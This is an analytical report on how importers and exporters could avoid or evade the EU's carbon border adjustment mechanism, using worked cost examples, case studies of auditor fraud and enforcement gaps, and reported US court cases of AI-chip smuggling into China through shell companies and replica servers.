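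Transshipment means moving goods through a third country in a way that hides their origin or destination. It could cut the carbon charge in two ways. CBAM's default values differ between countries, so importers may pay less on steel that passes for another country's. Importers also pay no charge on goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, because those countries take part in the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it.

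The gain depends on which emissions figure the importer uses. Suppose a ship carries 20,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil from a mill in country A, where the default value, with its mark-up, is 4.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. In country B, a convenient port of call, the default is 2.2. The mill has a verified actual value of 2.0, like the blast-furnace mill in the first section. The two default values are invented, and the deduction for free allowances stays at 1.336 tonnes throughout. At the certificate price of €82.32, the charge on the whole shipment would be:

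| Emissions figure | Declared as A's steel | Declared as B's steel | Declared as an exempt country's steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country default | €4.39 million | €1.42 million | nothing |
| Verified actual value | €1.09 million | €1.09 million | nothing |

The detour through B saves €2.96 million, or €148 a tonne, with default values but nothing with the actual value, because the charge then depends on emissions at the plant that made the steel. Even if a mill in B rolled the coil from A's slabs, the slabs would count as a covered input, so the coil's emissions figure would include theirs. A false claim of Swiss origin saves money in both cases, since exempt goods need no emissions figure.

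The mill in this example has no reason to take the detour through B, because verification cuts its bill more. For a dirtier mill with real emissions of 3.0 tonnes, the charge on a truthful actual value would be €2.74 million, and B's default would cut that by €1.32 million. So the steel that takes the detour is likely to come from the dirtiest mills, and B's default will understate its emissions.

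Under EU customs law, a good originates in the country where it last underwent substantial processing. Transferring coil between ships in B doesn't count, so an importer who then declares B as the origin is making a false declaration, which is evasion. Rolling slabs into coil in B may count. If it does, the importer can truthfully declare B as the origin and use B's default value, which is avoidance.

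The European Commission's December 2025 proposal included a clause aimed at this second practice, which would count "artificially adjusting the supply chains" to benefit from lower default values as circumvention. The clause may have been dropped during the negotiations. Even if it was kept, the usual remedy is to add a product to the list of covered goods, which would not help with coil because it is already on the list. The Commission could raise B's default value instead, but honest exporters in B would then pay more too.

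### What anti-dumping cases show about rerouting

There are hardly any cases of rerouting to avoid CBAM yet, but there are plenty involving EU anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a country's exporters sell at unfairly low prices. In 2011 the EU imposed duties of up to 62.9% on glass-fibre mesh from China, which builders use to reinforce plaster. The trade kept moving to countries the duty didn't cover, so the EU extended it to mesh arriving from Malaysia in 2012, from Taiwan and Thailand in January 2013, and from India and Indonesia that December.

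A steel case comes closer to CBAM. In 2020 the EU put a 17.3% duty on hot-rolled stainless steel from Indonesia. Indonesian slabs then went to Turkey for rolling, and in 2023 the EU extended the duty to this steel when it came from Turkey. The €148 a tonne in the example above is about a third of the €430 price of the Indian coil in the first section, so a large gap between default values could give exporters at least as strong a reason to reroute goods as that duty did.

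These cases are a good guide to the part of CBAM that uses default values, because default values and anti-dumping duties both depend on the country of origin. They are little help in understanding importers who use actual values. They also can't be used to calculate a rate of evasion, since the EU usually investigates after a European producer complains.

Anti-dumping law also has a clearer test than the proposed CBAM clause. Assembly in a third country counts as circumvention only if parts from the targeted country make up at least 60% of the parts' total value and assembly adds no more than 25% of the manufacturing cost. The CBAM clause has no such thresholds, so its reach would depend largely on how officials and courts read "artificially".

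Actual values protect against rerouting only if the steel comes from the plant named on the declaration. The Commission therefore wants the power to demand evidence that the declared plant made the goods in the declared period. It considered requiring this evidence for every declaration based on actual values, but chose to limit the routine requirement to higher-risk goods and countries. In October 2025 it also proposed, for its separate steel quotas, that importers state where the steel was melted and poured. This rule would be harder to evade by processing steel in another country, because rolling a slab in Turkey can change its customs origin but not where it was melted.

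### Declaring a different customs code

*Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) applies to the goods listed by customs code in its Annex I. An importer who declares coil under a code that isn't on the list avoids the whole charge, which in the example is €54.68 a tonne with the actual value and €219 with A's default. This is evasion if the importer knows the code is wrong.

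Customs officers are more likely to catch misdescribed goods than a false emissions figure, because they can open the container. A laboratory can measure the alloy content of a steel sample, but not how much CO2 the mill emitted to make it. However, officers inspect only a small share of goods, and some false descriptions don't require a different customs code. For example, cement's emissions depend heavily on its share of clinker, the kiln-fired material that millers grind into cement, and a fertiliser's emissions depend on its nitrogen content. Under its proposal, the Commission could require importers to state such details in the customs declaration, which would give officers a specific claim to test.

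Exporters can lawfully avoid a charge by changing a product slightly so that it actually belongs under another code. In 2018 the EU imposed anti-dumping duties on certain corrosion-resistant steel from China. Exporters made small changes, such as oiling the surface, that took the steel outside the legal description, and in 2020 the EU extended the duties to the modified steel. Chinese exporters of molybdenum wire did this twice. The original duty applied to wire that was at least 99.95% pure, so they sold slightly less pure wire until the EU extended the duty to it in 2013. They then sold thicker wire, which the EU added in 2015.

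CBAM's remedy for slight modification is weaker than the one in anti-dumping law. In an anti-dumping case, customs can register imports from the day the investigation opens and later collect the duty back to that date. Customs can't collect the carbon charge retroactively, so an exporter who finds a new variant keeps whatever it saved before the Commission listed that variant.

### Turning the metal into something else first

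Goods can also avoid the charge, without any manipulation of customs codes, by being made into a product that the charge doesn't cover. If a factory in Turkey presses steel coil into brackets and sells them to the EU, the importer owes no carbon charge as long as brackets are not on the list of covered goods. A factory in Germany that presses the same brackets pays for the carbon in its steel, either through the charge on imported coil or through the higher price of European coil. Avoiding the charge gives the Turkish factory a cost advantage of at most the charge on the steel in its brackets.

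That matters much more for simple products than for complex ones. By 2034, the charge on a tonne of the blast-furnace coil in the first section would be about €165 at today's certificate price. That would be 11% of the price of brackets selling for €1,500 a tonne, but 1.1% of the price of a €15,000 machine containing a tonne of steel. Few companies would move a machine factory to save 1.1%. Garaffa, Weitzel and Van der Vorst also name metal products as a sector where production could relocate, especially for simpler goods, in *Extending the scope of the EU CBAM to downstream goods*.

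This is avoidance, though the Council calls it circumvention in a note that Silva quotes. That word fits a company that moves its presses out of the EU to escape the charge, but it hardly fits a Turkish factory that has been making brackets for thirty years.

### The extension to 417 products

In response, the EU plans to apply the charge to the brackets as well. The provisional deal of December 2026 would add 417 customs codes in 2028. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) describes the added goods as containing a significant amount of iron, steel or aluminium and having undergone only minor processing or assembly. The Commission's original proposal covered about 180 products, including certain cargo vehicles but not passenger cars, according to IISD's *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism Is Set to Get Bigger*.

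The charge on the new goods would depend only on the emissions from making the materials in them, not on those from pressing or assembly. The coil's 2.0 tonnes of CO2 would count towards the charge on the bracket, so pressing it abroad would no longer save the importer anything.

Elise Viadere criticised the proposed extension in *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does*, published by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, two weeks before the deal. Viadere supports closing loopholes and including products whose makers might move abroad, but argues that other products on the list contain little carbon-intensive material or already come mostly from abroad. In Viadere's view, charging for those would do little against carbon leakage, while protecting European industry, raising consumer prices, adding paperwork and making CBAM harder to defend at the World Trade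 Organization.

The deal's three selection tests, listed in the first section, only partly address this. The import test requires imports to make up at least 10% of the EU market but sets no maximum, so a product that EU factories hardly make any more can pass easily, even though little production is left to move abroad.

The test that carbon costs reach 5% of a product's total cost ought to exclude products with little carbon-intensive material, but the revenue figures leave some doubt that it will. The deal would bring another €154 billion of annual imports under CBAM, according to EUbusiness. If carbon costs were 5% of the value of those goods, a full charge would raise about €7.7 billion a year. The Commission expected its own proposal to raise only €0.69 billion in 2035, partly because it covered fewer goods. The gap is probably also due to the Commission comparing carbon costs with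 a product's value added, which leaves out the cost of bought-in materials, so a product could pass with a carbon cost well below 5% of its price. If the deal uses a similar measure, many of the new goods will carry a very small charge, as Viadere feared.

Silva reports that associations of carmakers, parts suppliers and farm machinery makers asked for a gradual start because they lack reliable emissions data for products with many components. They fear having to use default values that overstate their emissions. The Commission's proposal would let it drop the mark-up on default values for some complex goods. That would be fairer to these importers, but it would weaken the incentive to supply actual values. More of the charge would then depend on the country of origin, and transshipment would become more attractive for the goods whose supply chains are hardest to trace.

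### Splitting imports among small importers

According to the European Commission, the 50-tonne yearly threshold exempts about 182,000 importers from CBAM and saves importers an estimated €1,123 million a year in administrative costs, while over 99% of emissions stay covered. That is about €6,200 per exempt importer. An importer of 50 tonnes of the coil with an actual value of 2.0 would owe €2,734 in 2026, so the paperwork could easily cost more than the charge.

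An importer who exceeds the limit owes the charge on the whole year's imports, so the 51st tonne of this coil would trigger a charge of €2,789. That makes it tempting to import that tonne under another company's name.

CBAM originally exempted each consignment worth up to €150, which gave traders a reason to split their shipments. The WTO Center's *What is considered a ‘consignment’?* notes that the CBAM regulation treats artificial splitting as circumvention. A 2025 regulation replaced the exemption with a yearly limit for each importer. In it, the European Union reasoned that this removes the risk of splitting, because all of an importer's shipments count towards the limit. However, an owner with several companies could still divide imports among them, since each company has its own limit.

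Twenty companies importing 50 tonnes of coil each could bring in 1,000 tonnes without a charge. With the actual value of 2.0, each would save €2,734 in 2026, which may not cover the cost of running the company. With country A's default value, each would save almost €11,000. The owner of the 20,000-tonne shipment in the earlier example would need 400 companies, though, and customs would probably notice 400 new importers buying the same coil from the same mill. Splitting therefore works better for small traders in high-emission goods than for importers of bulk steel.

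The arrangement's legal status depends on how the companies behave. If each company buys and sells on its own account, its declarations are true, although the authorities may still treat the arrangement as circumvention. If a company only lends its name to someone else's imports, it falsely declares who the importer is. The Commission's proposal would require customs agents who apply to act as CBAM declarants to identify the importers they represent, which could help officials spot a group of companies using the same agent.

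Online sales can split imports without shell companies, because each customer may count as a separate small importer. The December deal would require sellers to surrender certificates for all distance sales of covered goods from July 2028, whatever their value, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *CBAM* (2026).

The Commission reviews the threshold every year to keep at least 99% of emissions covered. If splitting became common, the Commission would have to lower the threshold, and honest small importers would have to do the paperwork again.

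### Cement that goes to Britain instead

Some goods avoid the EU's carbon charge by never entering the EU. Hub-4's *Importers diverting cement to the UK following EU carbon border rules* reports that cement from outside the EU made up 29.3% of UK cement imports in January–September 2026, up from 17.1% a year earlier. The figures come from the Mineral Products Association, which represents British cement makers and wants a strict British charge, but it took them from official customs data. According to the association, imports from outside Europe are at their highest level since records began in 2000.

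The timing fits CBAM, which started charging in January 2026 while Britain had no carbon border charge. But the customs data don't show which countries the cement came from, or whether the same plants used to sell it to the EU. Changes in price and demand may also have contributed.

Even if CBAM caused the whole shift, this is trade diversion, not evasion. A Turkish plant that sells to Britain owes the EU nothing, and nobody has to hide the sale. The EU still charges for carbon in its own market. The problem falls on Britain, where cement makers pay for their emissions under the UK's trading scheme and now compete with more imported cement that faces no carbon charge at the border. If they produce less as a result, carbon leakage has moved from the EU to the UK.

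Britain will introduce its own carbon border charge on 1 January 2027. World Cement's *UK provides illustrative CBAM rate for cement* (2026) reports an industry association's complaint that the government's illustrative rates are lower than the EU's, and that Britain won't use country-specific default values until 2029, so high-emission producers could pay too little. That is a fair objection, but the delay has one advantage, because an importer gains nothing by disguising a shipment's origin if the default is the same for every country.

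The EU and the UK have also agreed to link their emissions trading schemes (The Construction Index, *UK and EU link emissions trading*, 2026). A link could lead each side to exempt the other's goods from its border charge. But the consultancy EY sees significant differences between the two charges that could delay the exemptions (Silva, *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, 2026).

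Once the exemptions exist, the level of the British charge will matter to the EU too. Turkish cement that only passes through a British port would still count as Turkish and be subject to the EU's charge. But a company could ship Turkish clinker to Britain and grind it into cement there. If customs rules treated that cement as British, the company could send it to the EU after paying only the lower British charge.

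## Can embedded emissions be misreported without anyone noticing?

An importer can leave a coil's route, form and customs code unchanged and declare a false emissions figure. This is evasion, unlike resource shuffling, which needs no false figure. Inspecting the coil will rarely expose the false figure, because steel looks the same whatever its emissions. The evidence is in records, most of which are kept by the mill itself.

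Suppose a blast-furnace mill makes 1 million tonnes (Mt) of hot-rolled coil and 1 Mt of reinforcing bar a year, and emits 4.0 Mt of CO2 doing so. The correct figure for each product is then 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel.

### The coal yard

Most steelworks calculate their CO2 from the carbon in their fuel and materials, and don't measure it in the chimney. Leaving out the smaller sources and the carbon that stays in the steel, the calculation is

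$$\text{emissions} = \text{coal used} \times \text{carbon content} \times \tfrac{44}{12}$$

where 44/12 is the weight of CO2 that forms from each unit of carbon. If the mill uses 1.4 Mt of coal that is 78% carbon, the result is 4.0 Mt. If a laboratory report puts the carbon content at 74%, the result is 3.8 Mt, or 1.9 tonnes per tonne of steel. At the certificate price of €82.32, that lowers the charge by €8.23 a tonne.

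The mill could also leave out some coal deliveries, or overstate its output so that the same emissions are spread over more steel. Suppliers' invoices and rail or port records would contradict a false coal tonnage, and sales and tax records would contradict a false output. The carbon content is harder to check because it depends on a small sample that only the mill and the laboratory handle. The laboratory's copy would expose an altered report, but only a second test of the same coal would reveal a swapped sample.

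There is also a physical limit to how far the mill can understate its emissions. A blast furnace needs roughly half a tonne of coke and coal for each tonne of iron, so a very low figure would stand out, but one that is only 5% too low would look ordinary.

### Dividing emissions between products

The mill then has to divide its emissions between the coil and the bar. If it sells the bar at home, it gains by shifting emissions from the coil to the bar, for instance by recording more scrap in the coil than it really contained. Shifting 0.2 Mt lowers the coil's emissions to 1.8 tonnes per tonne of steel and raises the bar's to 2.2. The coal invoices don't help detect this, because the total is still correct, but the furnace logs would help, because they list what went into each batch of steel.

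The rules at least stop a mill from reporting only its cleanest batches. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2547* (2025) requires a plant to calculate one average for all goods with the same customs code, whichever furnace made them. If a site makes half its coil in a blast furnace at 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil and half from scrap at 0.3, all the coil counts as 1.15. The owner can't avoid the average by declaring the site to be two plants, unless there is a valid commercial reason for the split. A company with two mills in different cities can still send coil from the cleaner mill to the EU.

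### Inputs from other plants

Many exporters roll steel that someone else made. A rolling mill that buys slabs must count the emissions from making them, using either a verified figure from the slab maker or a default value. If it buys from several suppliers, it normally has to average their figures. But it may assign one supplier's slabs to a particular production process if it can prove that the process used only that supplier's slabs.

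A false claim about which slabs were used can therefore be profitable. Suppose half of a rolling mill's slabs come from a blast-furnace mill and half from a scrap mill, and rolling adds nothing to the charge. The average charge, based on the first section's figures for the two kinds of coil, would be €36.80 a tonne in 2026. If the rolling mill falsely claims that its EU orders used only scrap-based slabs, the charge falls to €18.92. By 2034 the saving would be about €70 a tonne. Steelmakers usually mark each slab with the number of the batch it came from, which can disprove the claim. Once the slab has been rolled into coil, only the rolling mill's records and the test certificates link it to that batch.

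A lie about the slab's country of origin can be worth far more if the exporter uses default values. EUROMETAL's *Italian rerollers and buyers call CBAM values ‘unworkable’* gives estimated charges of about €22 a tonne for Brazilian slab, €230 for Indian and €541 for Indonesian. An exporter with Indonesian slabs might therefore claim not to know their origin. The Commission foresaw this and gives an input of unknown origin the default value of the country with the highest emissions for that input, according to the recitals reproduced in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025) by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law.

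### The verifier's visit

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) requires accredited verifiers to trace a plant's figures back to the original records, compare them with outside data and redo calculations. The verifier must not have advised the plant on its monitoring, and a colleague who took no part in the verification must review the work. A lead auditor who has checked the same plant for five years in a row may not check it for the next three.

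The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) requires verifiers to visit plants in person in the first year and at least every second year after that. In the years between, they can visit virtually, or sometimes not at all, if nothing important at the plant has changed. On site, a verifier can find a furnace missing from the plans or a fuel line without a meter, but can't check a coal sample that someone swapped eight months earlier, because it has already been burned.

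The verifier has to ask the plant to correct any error, but can still approve the report if the uncorrected errors amount to no more than 5% of a good's embedded emissions. For coil with 2.0 tonnes of embedded emissions, that is 0.1 tonnes, or €8.23. This is 15% of the €54.68 charge, because importers pay for only part of the emissions in 2026. The free-allowance deduction has its own 5% margin, worth another €5.50. A plant that cheats carefully would stay within these margins, but it couldn't count on them, because verifiers must also use their judgement about smaller errors.

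Another rule forbids verifiers to issue a second report for the same plant and year. This stops a plant from collecting several reports and showing importers the best one, but the plant can still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency.

### The importer's declaration and the official review

The importer takes the figure from the verification report and enters it in the annual declaration. From January 2027, verifiers must issue their reports in the EU's central registry, so a forged report should be easy to spot. An importer could still use a genuine report for the wrong steel by naming a cleaner plant than the one that made it. Officials could add up all the declarations that name the plant and compare the total with the output in its report. This would expose the fraud if importers attributed 1.2 Mt of coil to the mill in the example, which makes 1 Mt. But if the mill sold them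 0.1 Mt and let them attribute another 0.2 Mt to it, the check would miss the fraud because the 0.3 Mt total is below the mill's output.

Importers can gain more subtly from the rule on production year. Goods count as made in the year they are imported unless there is enough evidence that the plant made them earlier. If a mill was dirtier in 2027 than in 2028, an importer who brings in 2027 stock in January 2028 has an incentive not to look for that evidence.

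National authorities and the Commission can review a declaration until the end of the fourth year after the year it was due. They can ask the verifier for its working papers, but the verifier is required to provide them, within 30 days, only if the plant has registered with the EU. Officials can spot a plant that reports much lower emissions than similar ones, but they have no power to search a steelworks in another country. If the plant and its verifier agree on a plausible lie and keep consistent records, officials will probably not detect it.

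### What a false figure is worth

Default values put an upper limit on what a plant can gain by lying. An importer may always use the default, even for steel from a dirtier plant, so nobody needs a false figure to pay less than the default would cost if the truth already does that, and nobody needs one to get down to the default either. With $P$ as the certificate price, $E$ as the true emissions, $D$ as the default with its mark-up and $F$ as the false figure, the gain per tonne is

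$$\text{gain} = P \times \left[\, \min(E, D) - F \,\right]$$

For most goods the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to Riddell and Bonnet (2026), in *Navigating the European Union’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*. For fertilisers it is only 1%. Suppose the default for coil is 2.5 tonnes before the mark-up and 2.75 with it, and three mills all consider claiming 1.8. With the free-allowance deduction fixed at the 1.336 tonnes from the first section, the charges per tonne of coil in 2026 would be:

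| True emissions | Cheapest lawful figure | Lawful charge | Charge on the false 1.8 | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 t | actual value, 2.0 | €54.68 | €38.22 | €16.46 |
| 2.4 t | actual value, 2.4 | €87.61 | €38.22 | €49.39 |
| 3.2 t | default value, 2.75 | €116.42 | €38.22 | €78.20 |

The dirtiest mill would owe €153.47 on its real emissions, so it already saves €37 lawfully by using the default. The mark-up is partly meant to limit this saving, but it also increases the reward for fraud. With a 30% mark-up, the default would be 3.25, so the mill would lawfully owe least by reporting its actual 3.2. Falsely reporting 1.8 would then save it €115 a tonne.

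A missing or unsatisfactory emissions report costs the importer money, not the government. Riddell and Bonnet calculate that the default value for flat-rolled steel from Vietnam leads to a charge of €87–150 a tonne, equivalent to a tariff of 12–22%. Default values are CBAM's best protection against sloppy data, because an exporter can't benefit from having no records. They protect much less against an exporter who fabricates good records.

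### Penalties

An importer pays a €100 penalty for each missing certificate and must still surrender the certificate. The penalty rises with inflation, and it is three to five times as high for a company that imports without authorisation. Authorities can also withdraw an importer's authorisation for serious or repeated breaches, which could be worse for a steel trader than the fine.

If only the money counted, cheating would pay whenever the chance of getting caught was below 45%, because a successful fraud gains €82.32 per certificate and a failed one loses €100. Riddell and Bonnet cite forecasts of an EU carbon price of €150–200 by 2034. At €150, with the penalty still at €100, that threshold would be 60%. The penalty is tied to consumer prices rather than the carbon price, so it deters less as carbon becomes more expensive.

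The penalty falls on the importer, who may have believed a false figure from a mill abroad. The mill can lose customers and its verifier can lose its accreditation, but the EU can't easily fine the mill. Importers can protect themselves through contracts, which Neder notes may pass the cost of a failed verification on to the supplier. This moves some of the risk to the company that knows the actual emissions.

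### How honest are auditors paid by the plant?

The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

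The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

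To check audits under the old system, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the other factories. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories there exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors. Factories under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest reduced their pollution the most.

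Gujarat already had safeguards that look much like CBAM's. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row. CBAM's rotation rule is weaker because it applies to the lead auditor, not the firm. CBAM also lets the plant choose and pay its verifier. Accreditation bodies watch verifiers at work, but this doesn't replace surprise repeat measurements, and CBAM has no programme for those.

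Still, the 29% can't be applied to steelworks. Gujarat's auditors recorded pollution at single moments, while a year of coal purchases leaves many invoices to check. But the auditors' false readings were easy to spot because so many fell just below the legal limit. CBAM has no such limit, and every tenth of a tonne left out of a report saves money, so false figures could be spread across the whole range. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would be enough without the repeat checks.

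### Falsified coal tests in China

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021 with power companies, is a closer parallel to CBAM. A company that didn't test the carbon content of its coal had to use a default value, which the government had deliberately set high. Real tests typically gave a value about a fifth lower, so a laboratory report could save a company a great deal of money.

In July 2021, officials in Inner Mongolia announced that a company in Ordos had altered its coal test reports. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment then sent inspectors to power companies and the firms that served them, and in March 2022 it named four consulting, testing and verification firms. The misconduct included forged test reports, fake coal samples and verification reports with false conclusions. A few months later the ministry lowered the default value for coal's carbon content by about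 8%, which made faking a test less profitable.

These cases don't show how common the fraud was, but they do illustrate the mark-up problem, because a high default meant to encourage testing also created a market for invented tests. The people who were supposed to ensure good data took part. State inspectors with the right to enter a power station exposed them, and EU officials don't have that right in China. China has since extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, so its authorities now hold a second set of figures for many plants that export to the EU. Those figures could help catch a plant that gave Beijing and Brussels different numbers. However, a low figure saves money in both systems, so a dishonest plant would probably give both the same one.

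### What two years of reporting showed

In the first three quarters after reporting began in October 2023, only 8–11% of reported imports came with actual emissions values, according to the European Commission's *On the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025). The share rose to 46% in the third quarter of 2024 and 53% by mid-2025. For consignments above 1,000 tonnes, it exceeded 90%.

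The Commission presents this as a success, and it does show that large exporters can produce a figure when a customer insists. But no accredited verifier had to check the figures, so they may have been wrong. The jump also came just as importers lost the general right to use default values. From then on, they had to supply an actual value or show that they had tried and failed to get one, so a supplier with poor records had a reason to send a figure anyway.

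The Commission based the mark-ups on how much plants inside the EU differ from their average because it was difficult to verify that plant data from abroad were good enough, according to the recitals on Europalov. Reported figures did affect some default values, but mainly by raising them. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* explains that the Commission could replace its original estimate for a product and country with a value that only a tenth of the reported figures exceeded. It did so only if it had more than 30 data points, the country supplied more than 3% of imports, and the new value raised the default. Exporters therefore couldn't lower their country's default by reporting low emissions.

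### Registration, proof of production and guarantees

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would close some of these gaps. Foreign plants can currently choose whether to register with the EU, but under the proposal they would have to register before importers could use their actual values. This matters because officials have a right to the verifier's working papers only for registered plants.

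The Commission wants to demand proof of where and when higher-risk goods were produced, which importers could provide with batch numbers, test certificates and transport documents. This would make it harder to falsely name a cleaner plant or choose a favourable year. It would not reveal a false coal test, because the steel would still have come from the stated plant and year.

Authorities could also require a financial guarantee from importers in more cases, and draw on it if the importer surrendered too few certificates. An importer who brought in steel in January 2026 doesn't have to surrender certificates until September 2027, and a review may come years later. By then, a company with few assets may have closed. A guarantee would keep the money available, but authorities would still have to discover that it was owed.

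Under the proposal, changes that require work on the registry would apply only from January 2028.

### What exporters object to

Measuring emissions honestly can cost small exporters more than it saves them. Neder estimates that a Chinese producer of flat steel may be better off using default values if it exports less than 550 tonnes to the EU in 2026, or less than 350 tonnes in 2034. If the default added €100 a tonne to the charge, a threshold of 550 tonnes would imply monitoring and verification costs of about €55,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large mill. Verifiers are also scarce, although Neder expects firms already accredited for the EU's carbon market to get fast-track approval. These firms can use local companies for site visits in China.

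Neil Miao, who exports metal hardware from Hebei, received a spreadsheet from a German customer asking for the factory's exact coordinates and the carbon intensity of its materials (Wu 2026, *'It's absurd'*). His company couldn't track most of this and sometimes didn't understand the questions, but heard that the goods wouldn't clear customs unless it filled in the form. CBAM allows importers to use default values in such cases, so the customer was asking for more than the law required. A small supplier under that kind of pressure may well invent a number without intending to defraud anyone.

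Larger exporters worry about trade secrets, because a full emissions report reveals fuel use, output and suppliers. Under the European Commission's rules, a registered plant can give the importer a summary and keep the full report for the verifier and the authorities. Importers may still ask for the full report, since they pay if the figure is wrong. Neder suggests that a supplier could offer a cash deposit or bank guarantee instead of the report. That protects the supplier's secrets but removes a useful check, because a steel buyer who knows the industry may notice an implausible number sooner than an official would.

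Sandbag's *Position Paper on CBAM amendment* (2026) proposes a voluntary version of the national-average charge from the second section. Countries that opted in would avoid the mark-up, and their exporters would save the cost of monitoring and verification. No plant could then gain by falsifying its own figure for the EU, but the exporting country's government would have a reason to understate its national average.

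## How do smugglers and shell companies get AI chips into China?

Chip smugglers usually lie about where the goods are going or who is buying them, while a steel mill that misreports its emissions lies about how it made the steel. Diversion means moving a chip from its declared buyer, place or use to a forbidden one. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, hides the real buyer by putting another name on the order. Many schemes use both. Much of the detail in American court files is still allegation.

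### From Nvidia to the data centre

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build servers, such as Supermicro and Dell. These companies install the chips, usually eight to a server, and sell the servers to distributors or to companies that run data centres. A data-centre company may then rent the computing power to someone else. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one order for 750 servers at $170 million, or about $227,000 each.

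Each company in this chain knows its own customer but often very little about that customer's customers. The server maker knows the delivery address, but after delivery it mostly has to rely on what the buyer tells it, unless it sends someone to look.

Governments can lose track at the same point. In a fraud case that Fortune (2025) covered, servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam didn't know whether they had stayed there, and his government had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information.

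A company breaks US export rules if it sells a chip while knowing, or having good reason to know, that the buyer will send it to China without a licence. The law doesn't require sellers to know where every chip is. BIS publishes a list of red flags that should make a seller stop and ask questions, such as a customer with no background in the business or a freight company listed as the final destination. A seller that asks and gets a convincing false answer will usually have a good defence.

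### Replica servers for the inspectors

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a large Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang got a South-East Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers and pose as the end user. The servers, many assembled in the United States, allegedly went through Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China without a licence.

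Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department said at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it did not put a figure on the rest of the diversion. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. The other servers may also have gone to China, since investigators describe Company-1 as a pass-through.

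A deadline may explain the rush that spring. A rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration would have required exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to much of the world from 15 May 2025. BIS didn't announce until 13 May that it would scrap the rule.

To account for the missing servers, the conspirators then allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses. Supermicro's compliance staff inspected some of these during an audit in August 2025. In December, about seven months after the servers from the spring had gone, a Commerce Department officer came to check the same purchases. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for the visit by putting labels and serial numbers on the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing so.

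An inspector who counts boxes and checks serial numbers against an invoice won't notice a good replica, though asking someone to switch it on would probably expose it. A member of Supermicro's own board had also allegedly arranged the orders, a problem the company's compliance staff couldn't solve by visiting a warehouse.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it very likely that the scheme was real, but it doesn't prove anything against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced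 the charges. They did not charge Supermicro, which ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two.

The Justice Department did not explain, when it announced the case, what first made investigators suspicious. The camera footage must have helped, but investigators could use it only once they knew which warehouse to ask about.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The smugglers in the Operation Gatekeeper case bought chips inside the United States and shipped them out themselves. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers to hide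 what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in funding came by bank transfer from China.

Prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China, less than a third of the headline figure, which also counts attempts. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that court documents show Hsu ordered or tried to order $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina but paid only $53 million. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the $50 million that reached China would be fewer than 2,000 chips.

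Two other men, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan, had been arrested and charged but not convicted when the department announced the operation in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates used straw purchasers, who order goods in their own names for someone else, and told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

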